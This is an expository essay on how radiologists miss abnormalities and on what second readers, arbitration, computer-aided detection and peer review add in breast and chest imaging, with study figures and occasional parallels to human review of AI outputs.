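A reader who never looked at a nodule needs someone, or some software, to point to it. Experiments by Kundel's group show that pointing also helps when the reader has already looked at the nodule. In 1990 the group had a computer circle every place on a chest X-ray where a reader's gaze had rested for more than a second, and then let the reader look again. Krupinski and colleagues report that correct detections rose by 20% and false positives fell by 27%, compared with a second look without circles.

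Krupinski and colleagues then tried to find out why circles work, using tumours so faint that five trainee radiologists did no better than guessing in free search. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random image with a tumour as more suspicious than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The trainees scored 0.50 in free search, 0.61 when they knew in advance which place to judge, and 0.77 when a circle also marked the place on the image. The researchers think the circle reduces distraction from the surrounding anatomy. But trainees detected tumours outside the circle less well than those inside it.

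This is hard to square with the divided films, where cutting off the surroundings did harm. One difference is that the circles marked places already chosen for judgement, half of which held a tumour, while readers of the divided films had to find their own candidates. Nor does feedback about gaze always help: Wu and Wolfe cite two studies of other search tasks in which it did not. (Researchers have since begun to track readers' eyes while software draws boxes on the image, as Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) did in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*.)

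Pointing out one abnormality does little to help radiologists find others on the same image. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, gave radiologists prompts that marked every added nodule and nothing else. Even these prompts did not counteract satisfaction of search for the unmarked abnormalities. A checklist did not help in an earlier experiment either, but Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* that readers had to turn away from the image to use it.

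Adamo and colleagues report that, in simple displays of letters, people miss fewer of the remaining targets when the first is removed after they find it. For a person reviewing AI-written text, the nearest equivalent would be to correct the first error and then reread the corrected version, instead of reading on with the error still in view.

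## Double reading in breast screening, 1980s–2020s

Many of the breast screening programmes that European countries began to set up in the 1980s adopted double reading, which most tuberculosis services had decided they could not afford. Scotland has used it since 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, by Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, found little direct evidence that double reading worked in national programmes, although about half of the countries with mammography screening were already using it.

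### Three rules for combining two readings

A programme with two readers needs a rule for when they disagree. It can recall a woman if either reader wants to, or only if both do. It can also use arbitration, in which a third reader or a joint discussion settles the disagreement.

To compare the rules, suppose that each reader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. The arbitrator reviews only the cases on which they disagree, and recalls 80% of those women who have cancer and 30% of those who do not. If the readers' errors are independent, of every 100 women with cancer, both readers flag 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49, neither flags 9, and only one flags the other 42. Recalling every woman flagged by at least one reader catches 91 of the 100 cancers, recalling only those flagged by both catches 49, and arbitration catches 49 + 0.8 × 42 ≈ 83.

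If the readers' errors overlap, both might miss 22 of the 100 cancers instead of 9, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. Both might also flag 12 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with about one if their errors were independent, because some healthy breasts look suspicious to everyone.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent errors | Specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity, overlapping errors | Specificity, overlapping errors |
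|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 97.0% | 70% | 97.0% |
| Recall if either says so | 91% | 94.1% | 78% | 95.2% |
| Recall only if both say so | 49% | 99.9% | 62% | 98.8% |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 83% | 98.2% | 75% | 97.7% |

Arbitration is the only rule here that outperforms a single reader on both measures. Overlap reduces the benefit of every rule that raises sensitivity. Under the "either" rule, for example, it reduces the number of extra cancers the second reader finds from 21 per 100 to 8.

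Readers' errors overlap a great deal, as Yerushalmy's model of easy and hard films would predict. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed English mammograms that two readers had interpreted without seeing each other's decisions. Among women who had attended before, 5,577 had a cancer that was found at that screen, before the next one, or at the next one. Neither reader recalled 2,464 of these women, compared with about 1,340 expected if their errors had been independent. Many of the cancers in this group were probably not visible yet, since 2,117 of the 5,577 were found only at the next screen, but a second reader can't find those either. False positives overlapped even more. Both readers recalled 4,924 women who had no cancer, compared with about 260 expected if their errors had been independent.

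The same data show why a high rate of agreement can be misleading. The two readers agreed on 97% of the women, mostly because both correctly cleared so many healthy women. Among the 3,113 women with cancer whom at least one reader recalled, the readers disagreed on 18%. Two people who check mostly sound AI outputs will also agree nearly all the time, whether or not they are good at finding the faulty ones.

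### How many more cancers the second reader finds

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) bring together seven studies with 593,318 mammograms, nearly all on film. Double reading with some way of settling disagreements found about 8% more cancers than single reading, or 37 more per 100,000 mammograms. It also led to about 480 more women being recalled per 100,000, though that estimate is less certain.

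Four studies give more detail on what each second reading yields. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed 106,093 Dutch mammograms for which two radiologists discussed their disagreements. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso and colleagues, 2016) studied a Spanish programme that used discussion or arbitration to settle disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, which used arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch region that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

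| Study | Women screened | Extra cancers | Increase in cancers found | Second readings per extra cancer | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duijm and colleagues | 106,093 | 36 | 7% | 2,900 | +10% |
| Posso and colleagues | 28,636 | 11 | 8% | 2,600 | +3% |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | 805,206 | 627 | 10% | 1,300 | −14% |
| Coolen and colleagues | 99,013 | 82 | 13% | 1,200 | +21% |

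The last column depends mainly on the rule. In England, first readers recommended recalling 4.8% of women, and at least one reader recommended recalling 6.2%, but arbitration reduced the final recall rate to 4.1%. The English programme found more cancers and recalled fewer women than its first readers would have alone.

Double reading found 11 cancers that single reading of the same women would have missed. Posso and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.77), but their p-value matches a test that assumes the two strategies were tried on different women.

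Much also depends on who does the second reading. In the 2009 Dutch study, two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. (The net gain was 36 because one cancer that a first reader had flagged was dismissed after discussion.) The researchers also calculated what would happen if a pair of radiographers, the cheaper staff who take the X-rays, replaced the second radiologist and every flag led to a recall. Sensitivity would have been 75%, compared with 69% for two radiologists, and the recall rate would have risen from 1.4% to 2.0%.

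*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer that the first reader missed and the second caught. A 52-year-old woman's mammogram showed a faint patch near the edge of the image. The first reader did not report it, probably because of its position, but the second did. Ultrasound found nothing, but an MRI scan and a biopsy showed that the patch was an invasive cancer.

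All four studies share a weakness. Their "single reading" figures come from first readers who knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently if they were the only reader. If first readers are less careful because they expect a second reading, some of the extra cancers the second reader finds are ones the first reader would have found alone. An organisation that adds a second review of its AI outputs should expect the same difficulty in working out what that review contributes.

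It is also uncertain how much the extra cancers matter. In England, 31% of those found only by the second reader were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm on average) and less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. The second reader may be catching dangerous cancers early, or some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The best evidence of benefit is that fewer cancers appear between screens. Across three studies in the European Commission's review, the rate was 22% lower with double reading, at 172 rather than 220 per 100,000 mammograms. The review found no estimate of the effect on deaths, and its panel made only a conditional recommendation in favour of double reading.

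### Second readings outside screening

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies, excluding any that dealt only with mammography or screening. Second readers found significant discrepancies in 0.4% to 22% of cases, depending largely on the setting. In general, double reading raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. For breast MRI, sensitivity rose from 80% to 91% while specificity fell from 88% to 81%. For lung cancer on chest X-rays, adding a second independent reader raised sensitivity from 33% to 46% and lowered specificity from 92% to 87%. When two readers looked at the X-rays together and agreed on an answer, sensitivity was only 37%, but specificity did not fall.

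In one of the reviewed studies, each added reader improved detection by less than the one before. One reader found 64% of lung nodules on chest CT, two found 79% and three found 87%. If the readers' errors had been independent, two would have found 87% and three would have found 95%.

A disagreement between readers often makes no difference to the patient. In a study of 512 CT scans of injured people, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but doctors changed the treatment in only 2.3% of cases. Reports changed most often when the second reader was a specialist in that part of the body. Geijer and Geijer conclude that it may be more efficient to give the case to a specialist in the first place than to have two generalists read it. They also warn that these studies usually used the specialist's reading as the reference standard, so they could not detect the specialist's errors.

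### When the second reader can see the first answer

In a 1967 book on radiologists' errors, M. J. Smith used the term "alliterative error" for a mistake that one reader makes and another repeats. Two large studies of breast screening have since measured how far second readers follow the first.

The Dutch study, which the English image-reading guidance cites, came close to an experiment. Between 2009 and 2011, a region in the south of the Netherlands alternated each month between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it. The region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Dutch results and reports the English study, which covers 1,119,191 women at 43 centres that all arbitrate disagreements. In England, the screening software recorded whether the first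 reader's decision was hidden, and it was hidden for 34% of the women.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded | England, blinded | England, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22% | 21% |

Blinding raised sensitivity substantially in the Netherlands but made no difference in England. Part of the Dutch gain may have come from readers recalling women more readily, since false positives also rose, from 2.2% to 2.6%. But by the d′ formula, that alone would have raised sensitivity only to about 78%. The rest of the gain suggests that blinded pairs were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, although with a few hundred cancers in each group it could be chance.

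The two countries' results also suggest that second readers followed different kinds of answer. Where either reader can trigger a recall, a second reader who copies a colleague's "recall" changes nothing, because the woman will come back anyway. The lower Dutch recall rate without blinding therefore suggests that second readers who saw "no recall" passed some women they would otherwise have flagged. (First readers may also have behaved differently when a colleague would see their answers.)

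Second readers in England seem to have copied the first reader's decision only when it was to recall the woman. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also chose recall in 74.7% of cases when the first decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Among those the first reader had not recalled, the second reader's recall rate was 2.3% either way. Copied recalls matter because cases on which both readers agree often skip arbitration, which would have decided against recalling some of those women.

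The English comparison is much larger but harder to interpret, because it is mostly between centres that had chosen different practices. First readers also recalled fewer women when second readers were blinded (5.1% against 5.4%), even though first readers had no earlier decision to see. This suggests that the centres differed in some other way. However, the six centres that used both methods also had a lower recall rate with blinding.

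Following a colleague's "no recall" is the more worrying of the two habits for human review of AI, because a finished AI output is in effect presented as sound, and the reviewer has to notice when it is not. The Dutch results suggest that seeing a colleague's "no recall" makes readers miss more cancers, but the English results do not. Both studies support an easy precaution when two people check the same output, which is to have each record a verdict before seeing the other's.

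### What arbitration loses

An arbitrator sees only cases that at least one reader has flagged. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that arbitration therefore cannot raise the sensitivity of the two readings, only their specificity. It cannot find more cancers than recalling everyone whom either reader flags, and it may find fewer.

In some studies, arbitration missed few cancers. In Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, two radiologists still disagreed about 183 of 65,779 women after discussing the cases. A panel of three other radiologists recalled 89 of these women, of whom 20 had cancer. Of the 94 it did not recall, three had a cancer at the disputed spot when they returned two years later. The panel had a low threshold for recall, since one vote was enough.

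Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway, where readers discuss every case in which either of them has seen anything suspicious. After discussion, the readers dismissed 30,242 women, of whom 394 had a cancer diagnosed before or at the next screen. The researchers counted women rather than suspicious spots, so the 394 will include some whose cancers were not dismissed in discussion, because they were somewhere else or too small to see. If the dismissed women had developed cancer as often as women whom neither reader had flagged, there would have been roughly 160 cases. The excess is about 230, compared with 3,024 cancers the programme found at the original screen.

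The heaviest losses occurred when radiologists judged flags raised by less senior staff. In the 2009 study by Duijm and colleagues, radiographers had flagged 713 mammograms that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists looked at these again, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and recalled 122 women, 36 of whom had cancer. The 591 women they did not recall included another 28 with cancer, so the review rejected 44% of the cancers that the radiographers had caught and the radiologists had missed. Recalling all 591 would have meant recalling about 20 healthy women for every extra cancer found, so the review was not careless. But it shows that pointing out a cancer often does not convince an expert that it is there.

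Arbitration can also cancel the benefit of blinding. The Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements from their blinding study. With blinded readers, this would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and sensitivity from 83% to 76%, about the level of non-blinded reading without arbitration. The third radiologist knew that the decisions would not affect any patient, so arbitration might have different results in practice.

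A partial solution is to arbitrate only the doubtful flags. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tested this in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*. A third reader settled disagreements in which the reader who wanted a recall had put the woman in the lowest category of suspicion. This reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity or the number of cancers found. A team reviewing AI outputs could likewise let any reviewer who is confident of a serious error block the output, and discuss only the weaker objections.

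### Costs, and the American alternative

According to the European Commission's guidelines, one reading of a mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average. At the yields in the four studies above, finding one extra cancer takes a second reader about 11 to 39 hours, not counting discussions. Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a Dutch screen in 2014 at €66, of which less than 10% was spent on the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second cost at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer, plus the cost of tests for six or seven healthy women.

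Hospital scans take much longer to read than screening mammograms. Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that Norwegian hospitals spent 20–25% of their radiologists' working hours on double reading a third of all examinations. A second check of a long AI output is likely to be similarly time-consuming. Even in screening, a shortage of radiologists has led programmes to test AI as the second reader.

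American programmes rarely use double reading, as NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* notes. They recall more women instead. Duijm and colleagues cite an American study in which radiologists' recall rates ranged from 7.7% to 17.2%, compared with 0.9% to 1.5% among the eight radiologists in their own study. American women also usually have a mammogram every year or two, whereas English women have one every three years. A defender of single reading can argue that a radiologist who recalls women more readily will catch some of the cancers a second reader would have caught, and that a woman whose cancer is missed will soon have another mammogram.

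The figures from Coolen and colleagues allow an estimate of the false alarms implied by the first part of that argument. The first readers had a sensitivity of 71% and recalled 2,312 healthy women. Adding the second reader raised sensitivity to 81% and the number of healthy women recalled to 2,842. By the d′ formula, a single reader who reached 81% by lowering the criterion would have recalled about 4,600 healthy women. The exact figure depends on the simplest version of the theory, but adding a second reader clearly raised sensitivity with fewer false alarms than lowering the criterion would have. For AI outputs, the choice depends on how much work a false alarm creates. If it means rerunning an automated test, one very suspicious reviewer may take less work overall than two ordinary ones.

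The second part of the argument is harder to dismiss, because a new mammogram can show a cancer that was invisible on the old one, no matter how many people read the old one. A new mammogram helps less with fast-growing cancers, which may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Some American radiologists might also benefit from discussing doubtful cases, even without adopting full double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that a study led by Nuala Healy found that such discussions reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers found. It also reports that an accompanying editorial suggested regular informal meetings for the United States.

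## Computer-aided detection in practice, 1998–2015

Few American screening services paid for a second radiologist, but from 1998 they could buy computer-aided detection (CAD) software for a second look. These programs, which predated the use of deep learning, marked suspicious spots on an image for the radiologist to check. CAD became routine in American breast screening within about ten years, before there was good evidence that it helped.

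### Two marks per case, nearly all of them false

CAD programs for mammograms looked mainly for clusters of tiny bright specks, called calcifications, and for dense patches, called masses. Engineers chose in advance which features to measure, such as the brightness of a speck or the sharpness of a patch's edge. (Deep-learning systems, which have since replaced CAD, learn such features from examples.) The programs marked any spot that scored high enough but did not indicate whether it was cancer, because their purpose was only to stop the radiologist from overlooking something.

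Radiologists were meant to search the image themselves first, then use the marks for a second look. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, made this sequence explicit in 2001 when it approved a similar program for chest X-rays.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation of ImageChecker, a widely used program, which found a sensitivity of about 90% and an average of 2.06 marks per case. At that rate, the program would place about 2,060 marks for 1,000 screened women, who would have perhaps five cancers among them. Even if every cancer were marked on both X-rays that show it, fewer than one mark in 200 would be correct.

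Most of those cancers would also be visible to the radiologist without help. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that, under the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

### Approval and payment

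The FDA approved ImageChecker in June 1998, six months after receiving the application. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the software had increased the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100.

Much of the early evidence measured what the software could mark, not how radiologists used the marks. Researchers collected earlier mammograms from women who later had breast cancer, asked radiologists which ones had warranted a recall, and ran CAD on them. In one study summarised by Stanford Health Care, 427 women with cancer had earlier mammograms, 286 of which showed something in retrospect. Most members of a panel who did not know the outcome would have recalled 112 of these women. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) also tested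 CAD on missed cancers. A correct mark on a missed cancer helps only if the radiologist acts on it and otherwise reads as carefully as before. Similarly, testing a program that flags possible errors in AI outputs on a set of known errors does not show how many more errors a person will catch with its help.

Insurance payments probably did more than evidence to spread CAD. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. By 2015, Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination, many private insurers paid over $20, and national spending on CAD exceeded $400 million a year.

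### Two large studies of American practice

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton published a study of CAD in ordinary clinics. The team had records on more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven facilities began using CAD in that period, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

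| | Fenton's team, before CAD | Fenton's team, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

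At the seven facilities in the earlier study, CAD brought more false positives and 20% more biopsies. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.32), because only 156 women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. The radiologists' d′, a measure of how well they told cancers from healthy tissue, was about the same before CAD (2.15) and after (2.13), so they seem mainly to have become more willing to recall women. Fenton's team concluded that accuracy had fallen, with the area under the ROC curve dropping from 0.919 to 0.871. That comparison also includes the 36 facilities that never used CAD, so it depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for differences between facilities.

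Lehman and colleagues studied only digital mammograms, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change their results. This makes it hard for supporters of CAD to attribute the earlier findings to film mammograms, early software, or radiologists who were still learning to use CAD.

Lehman and colleagues also separately analyzed 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This comparison is useful because it does not assume that CAD users are as skilled as non-users. However, the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. They may also have used CAD in clinics with different patients, or on harder cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

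In both studies, the cancers found with CAD included more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never cause harm. This makes sense because CAD was good at marking calcifications, a common sign of this form. In a commentary published with Lehman and colleagues' paper, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

### A British trial with a better result

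English researchers tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. The CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), enrolled 31,057 women at three centres. About 28 of every 30 women had their mammograms read both ways. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with double reading.

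The 227 cancers appear to be those that at least one procedure found. If so, both procedures found 170 of them, only double reading found 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the other 28. The two procedures found almost the same number of cancers, but whether an individual woman's cancer was found could depend on which one was used.

The trial had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it could not measure what the software added. Double reading usually finds around 8–10% more cancers than single reading, which suggests that CAD helped single readers find a similar share of extra cancers. The American results do not necessarily contradict this, because English readers recall far fewer women than American readers and may have more to gain from a prompt to reconsider a doubtful spot.

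In a more direct British test, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with ImageChecker and once without. Their sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

### When the software misses a cancer

Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know what happens when CAD fails, but the 50-reader test included only about 16 cancers that the software had not marked correctly. They therefore assembled 60 new mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, chosen so that CAD had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. Twenty readers from the earlier test interpreted the new set with CAD. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to interpret the same mammograms without CAD.

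| What CAD had done | Cancers | Readings with CAD that led to recall | Readings without CAD that led to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Average sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but sensitivity was still lower with CAD when these were excluded (61% against 73%).

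CAD may not have caused all of this gap. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the readers with CAD found fewer cancers even when the marks were correct. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. According to the signal detection formula, a shift in criterion large enough to explain the gap for correctly marked cancers would also explain the gap for cancers with marks only elsewhere. It would reduce detection of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 31%, but the readers with CAD detected only 21%. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for missing marks than for misplaced ones.

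Another experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. According to Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, radiologists identified 37.4% of the cancers that CAD did not mark when they read without it, and 30.1% when they read with it. For cancers that CAD marked, the figures were 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it.

A reader has some reason to relax when CAD marks nothing. Suppose that CAD leaves 10% of women with cancer and 30% of healthy women without any mark, and that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer. About 6 in 1,000 women with at least one mark then have cancer, close to the overall rate of 5 in 1,000, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 women with no marks. The absence of marks is more informative than their presence, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected. But a reader who relaxes on unmarked cases gives up the chance to catch cancers the software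 missed.

Readers were also poor at noticing that the software had become less reliable. Ten of the 20 readers with CAD answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier test, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. A team that uses an automated checker on AI outputs should not rely on its reviewers to notice when the checker starts missing more errors either. Planting known errors and counting how many the checker flags would be a more reliable test.

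### How an average of zero can hide help and harm

Suppose that CAD marks 80% of cancers. Its marks raise a reader's sensitivity by 3 percentage points on those cancers, and their absence lowers it by 12 points on the rest. The average effect is

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.

A trial that reported only overall sensitivity would show no effect from CAD. If the software marked 90% of cancers and readers reacted in the same way, average sensitivity would rise by 1.5 percentage points. If it marked 60%, average sensitivity would fall by 3 points. The average effect measured with one tool on one set of cases may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect with a different tool or different cases.

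Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for hidden effects of this kind in the data from the 50-reader test. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They rated each reader's skill without CAD as

sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for a perfect reader. They then used a statistical model to estimate how CAD changed the chance of recall for each combination of skill and difficulty.

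The 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, which is about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. The six strongest readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. Together, these changes add about 19 detections across all 3,000 readings, an increase of 0.6 of a percentage point that is easy to mistake for no effect.

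The finding about the strongest readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results, and this group had only six readers. Readers picked for high scores without CAD may also have been lucky that day, and would tend to do worse on another reading whatever the software did. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because skill as they measured it was only weakly related to sensitivity. On the harder cancers, the six readers fell from 40% without CAD to about 26% with it, below the 29% that the weaker readers scored without CAD. This gives Povyakalo and colleagues some support, because losing the benefit of luck should not take the strongest readers below average, but with so few readings, chance could still account for the difference.

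A later experiment, reported in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found no such split. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 81% to 84% among seven breast specialists and from 75% to 78% among 13 trainees. These totals do not separate cancers by difficulty, so CAD could still have harmed detection of the hardest ones. A team choosing an AI checker would be safer measuring reviewers separately on the errors the checker flags and the errors it misses.

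### Why CAD disappointed

Poor software is part of the explanation. CAD produced thousands of false marks and tended to miss the same cancers as people did. Povyakalo and colleagues found that it had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. A second reader, whether human or software, adds less when it misses the same cancers as the first. But weak software explains only why the benefit was small. A radiologist who ignored it would have done as well as before, so any real fall in sensitivity must have come from how people used it.

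Radiologists dismissed many correct marks. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described a study of 18,586 screening mammograms in which CAD reduced missed cancers by 5%. It could have reduced them by a further 16% if radiologists had acted on every marked cancer, so they lost about three-quarters of the possible benefit by dismissing correct marks. These dismissals are not surprising when more than 99% of marks are false. They also fit the eye-tracking evidence that readers look at many of the abnormalities they fail to report.

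Yet the marks did have some influence on radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers had appeared after a normal screening result. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32% to 42% and their recall rate among healthy women from 17% to 24%. The d′ formula gives 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. Much as in the 2007 study, the marks made radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at choosing which ones. Lehman and colleagues found no higher recall rate with CAD in later years, perhaps because radiologists had learned to discount the marks.

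Neither explanation accounts for radiologists who do worse with CAD than without it. They might do worse if they partly replaced their own search with a check of the marks. The low detection of unmarked cancers in the experiments above supports this idea, as do laboratory studies summarised in *The message matters*, in which people missed more cancers when CAD failed to highlight them than when they had no CAD. However, these results do not show how the readers used CAD. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, while others may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The second group would have been using CAD to help with diagnosis, which it was never designed to do.

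Both habits depart from the approved way of using CAD. If a radiologist searches as carefully as usual, makes a decision and then uses the marks only to add recalls, CAD cannot lower sensitivity. Accordingly, ImageChecker's labelling, which Povyakalo and colleagues quote, stated that the risk of missed cancers did not increase when radiologists used the device as instructed. But instructions may not be enough to ensure that radiologists use CAD this way. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, but did not require them to commit to a decision first.

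Lehman and colleagues describe several studies that did enforce this order. Radiologists recorded a decision without CAD, then immediately looked at the marks and recorded another. One of these studies is among the sources for the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% rise in sensitivity. But like first readers in double reading, these radiologists knew that a second look was coming and may have searched less carefully the first time. Researchers can detect that loss only by comparing them with radiologists who expect no help. Testing a review system that hides automated warnings until a person has recorded their own list of errors requires the same comparison, with reviewers who expect no warnings.

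## Peer review of radiology reports, from 2002

Second readers and CAD are meant to catch a mistake before it affects the patient. Peer review comes later, when a colleague checks a finished report for quality control. The best-known scheme is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002. By 2009, more than 10,000 radiologists in over 800 groups had joined (Jackson, Cushing and colleagues, 2009, *RADPEER Scoring White Paper*). RADPEER reviewers record a serious disagreement with fewer than one report in 100, but experts who reread CT scans without seeing the first report have had major disagreements with it in about one case in four.

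### Scoring a colleague's old report

Radiologists reading a new scan often already open the patient's earlier scans for comparison and form an opinion of the earlier report. If they score that report, RADPEER counts it as a peer review, according to ACR's *RADPEER* page.

The original scale ran from 1 (agreement) to 4 (an error that a radiologist should almost always avoid). The current scale, described in ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*, has three points and adds a letter to show whether the error is likely to matter to the patient.

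| Score | Meaning | Example unlikely to matter (a) | Example likely to matter (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer agrees | | |
| 2 | Understandable miss | Old, healed fracture visible on one view | Early lung cancer, seen on CT in retrospect |
| 3 | Radiologists should get this right most of the time | 5 mm kidney stone with no swelling of the kidney | Small bleed on the surface of the brain |

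The number therefore reflects how excusable the error was, not how much harm it could do. Missing an early lung cancer can receive a lower number than missing a harmless kidney stone.

A committee in the radiologist's own group must review scores of 2b or higher before they go to the ACR, and it can change them. Lower scores do not need this review, so the committee has more opportunity to lower a harsh score than to raise a lenient one.

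### Too few disagreements to judge a radiologist

O'Keeffe and colleagues (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, compared the results of their own trial in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, with published results, including those of Jackson and colleagues, those in *RADPEER quality assurance program* (Borgstede, Lewis and colleagues, 2004), and those of the University of Texas review of six community hospitals. The Texas review predates RADPEER, so its categories may not match RADPEER's exactly.

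| Study | Any disagreement (scores 2–4) | Serious disagreement (scores 3–4) |
|---|---|---|
| University of Texas, 1998 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Borgstede and colleagues | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Jackson and colleagues | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| O'Keeffe and colleagues | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At the rates in the two RADPEER papers, a reviewer finds an average of one serious disagreement in every 125 to 250 reports. This makes the scores a poor way to compare radiologists. Suppose 0.4% of an average radiologist's reports receive a serious score, compared with 0.8% of a weaker colleague's. After 200 reviews each, the average radiologist has a 45% chance of having no serious scores, and the weaker one has a 20% chance.

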